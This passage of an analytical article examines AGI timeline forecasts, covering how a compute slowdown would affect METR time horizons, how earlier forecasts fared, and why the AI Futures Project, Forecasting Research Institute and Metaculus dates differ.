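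The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate and the kind of task. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% reliability was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would reach years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted that the 90% horizon on the same tasks would be more like hours or days.

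### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues linked METR's series to compute in November 2025. Their model, in which algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, assumes that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute. Because horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, the team derived a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

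If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Both rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate doubles the doubling time.

The rule holds only if multiplying compute by a given amount always lengthens the horizon by the same factor. The team checked this with models of different sizes from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, because models within each family were trained in nearly the same way. On average, ten times as much compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after the team corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. But the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and the team inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

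The main scenario follows OpenAI's projected slowdown from about 2028, then keeps compute growth at the 2029–2030 rate. A second version of the model allows for the diminishing returns to compute that the leveling off suggests.

| Milestone | Success rate | Delay in the main scenario | Delay with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years | 7 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years (2029 to 2033) | – |
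| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years | – |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time before AI reaches them falls in the slow period. The same effect stretches the late tail in the tables above. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If the research workforce keeps growing while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

The main scenario's dates are already outdated because the team extrapolated from the older seven-month doubling time. From 16 hours in March 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a 160-hour working month around spring 2027 if it doubles every four months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every seven. AI would then pass the milestone before OpenAI's projected slowdown had much effect, and most of the four-year delay would disappear. Milestones for tasks that take a person years could still be delayed substantially.

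The recent acceleration is also a problem for the rule itself, because horizon growth sped up after 2024 and there is no evidence that training compute sped up to match. 80,000 Hours attributes the change to reinforcement learning, a better use of compute that the rule can't predict. If AI researchers speed up software progress without more chips, which the model rules out, the delays will also be shorter than predicted.

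### How earlier forecasts turned out

No forecast of AGI itself has come true or passed the last date in its range, so the track record consists of forecasts of inputs and intermediate milestones. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Cotra's 2020 projections of spending and hardware prices held up well, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Skill at forecasting other subjects hasn't always prevented such errors. A 2022 tournament asked 33 superforecasters, who had excellent records on political events, about AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, events have already contradicted some of their predictions about growth in training compute.

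Forecasts of AI test results have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but GPT-6 Astra had saturated even the test's hardest tier by September 2026.

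Forecasts of when AI will take over whole jobs have tended to be too early. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, its scenario of rapid automation, up from its earlier estimate of 65%. Its original model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, made his personal estimate later, 2030, to allow for unknown problems, and now thinks that date was closer to the truth.

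These errors could share a cause. More compute and better training may raise scores on clearly defined problems faster than they improve AI's ability to do a whole job. Forecasts based on benchmark progress would then predict AGI too early, even if the compute forecast was accurate.

Forecasts have also moved a lot in a short time. Metaculus's median was April 2030 in February 2025, had moved two years later by that August, and was 2033 by February 2026. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Estimates of how many chips the industry can make by 2030 changed far too little in that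 time to explain these shifts.

### Three forecasts from 2026

People cite forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus as dates for AGI, but each forecast is for something different.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, April) |
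| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of its panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | This happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus | One AI system passes four tests, including one of robotic skill | None | Between late 2030 and late 2032 |

The AI Futures Project now has three ways to date its automated coder: time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. It gives the last the most weight. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as productive, a gain of 1x over working without it. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19x. That takes

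log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

which leads to spring 2028. The result depends mostly on how useful AI is today. If the speed-up is already fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the date moves to autumn 2027. If it is only 1.04-fold, Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date is spring 2030. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

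The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. Its definition also requires the system to be on sale and to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of the system arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% gives about a 40% unconditional chance by 2050, so quoting 2050 as the panel's unconditional median makes its forecast sound earlier than it is.

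The Metaculus date is uncertain because the forecast has moved. Its *list of questions on AGI* showed October 2032 on July 26, 2026, while an undated version shows November 2030. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition of AGI both too strict, because robotics lags behind other AI, and too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to manage long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

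### How much of the disagreement is about compute

According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project expects AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks one to three years after an automated coder arrives. Counting from Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, that would be roughly 2029 to 2031, about 20 years before the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median.

Disagreement about compute supply can explain only a small part of that gap. If AGI needs 1,600 times Grok 4's physical compute, slowing growth from 4x to 1.4x a year after 2028 delays it by less than six years. In the combined example, where software keeps improving, the same slowdown delays the middle case by about one year. The AI Futures Project also expects compute growth to slow gradually, so its early dates don't depend on unusual optimism about supply.

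Disagreement about how much compute AGI needs could explain the whole gap between forecasts of 2030 and 2050. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year until the end of 2028 and 1.5x a year after that. It would reach about 290 times Grok 4's level by the end of 2030 and 640,000 times by the start of 2050. Two forecasters who agree on this growth could still choose those two dates if one thinks AGI needs 290x and the other thinks it needs 640,000x. Those requirements differ by a factor of about 2,200, and the range of existing estimates is far wider.

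The date also depends on how AGI is defined. Metaculus forecasters expect a "weakly general" AI system three to four years before one that meets the site's more demanding definition. Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of a question can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Some of the gap also arises because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

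One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey removes most of these differences. The Institute asked when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time on METR's test. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The best score when the survey began was 1.5 hours, so even the older seven-month doubling time would bring it to eight hours by autumn 2027. The experts also expected the longest horizon to reach only 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR published Mythos Preview's score of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts expected slower progress than the trend, and the meaning of AGI can't explain that difference.

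People who share a definition and a model can still disagree. Kokotajlo expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did, and Lifland wrote for the AI Futures Project that the biggest difference between them outside the model's parameters was probably intuition. Kokotajlo felt that recent progress in coding agents would lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across a wide range of AI questions, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.
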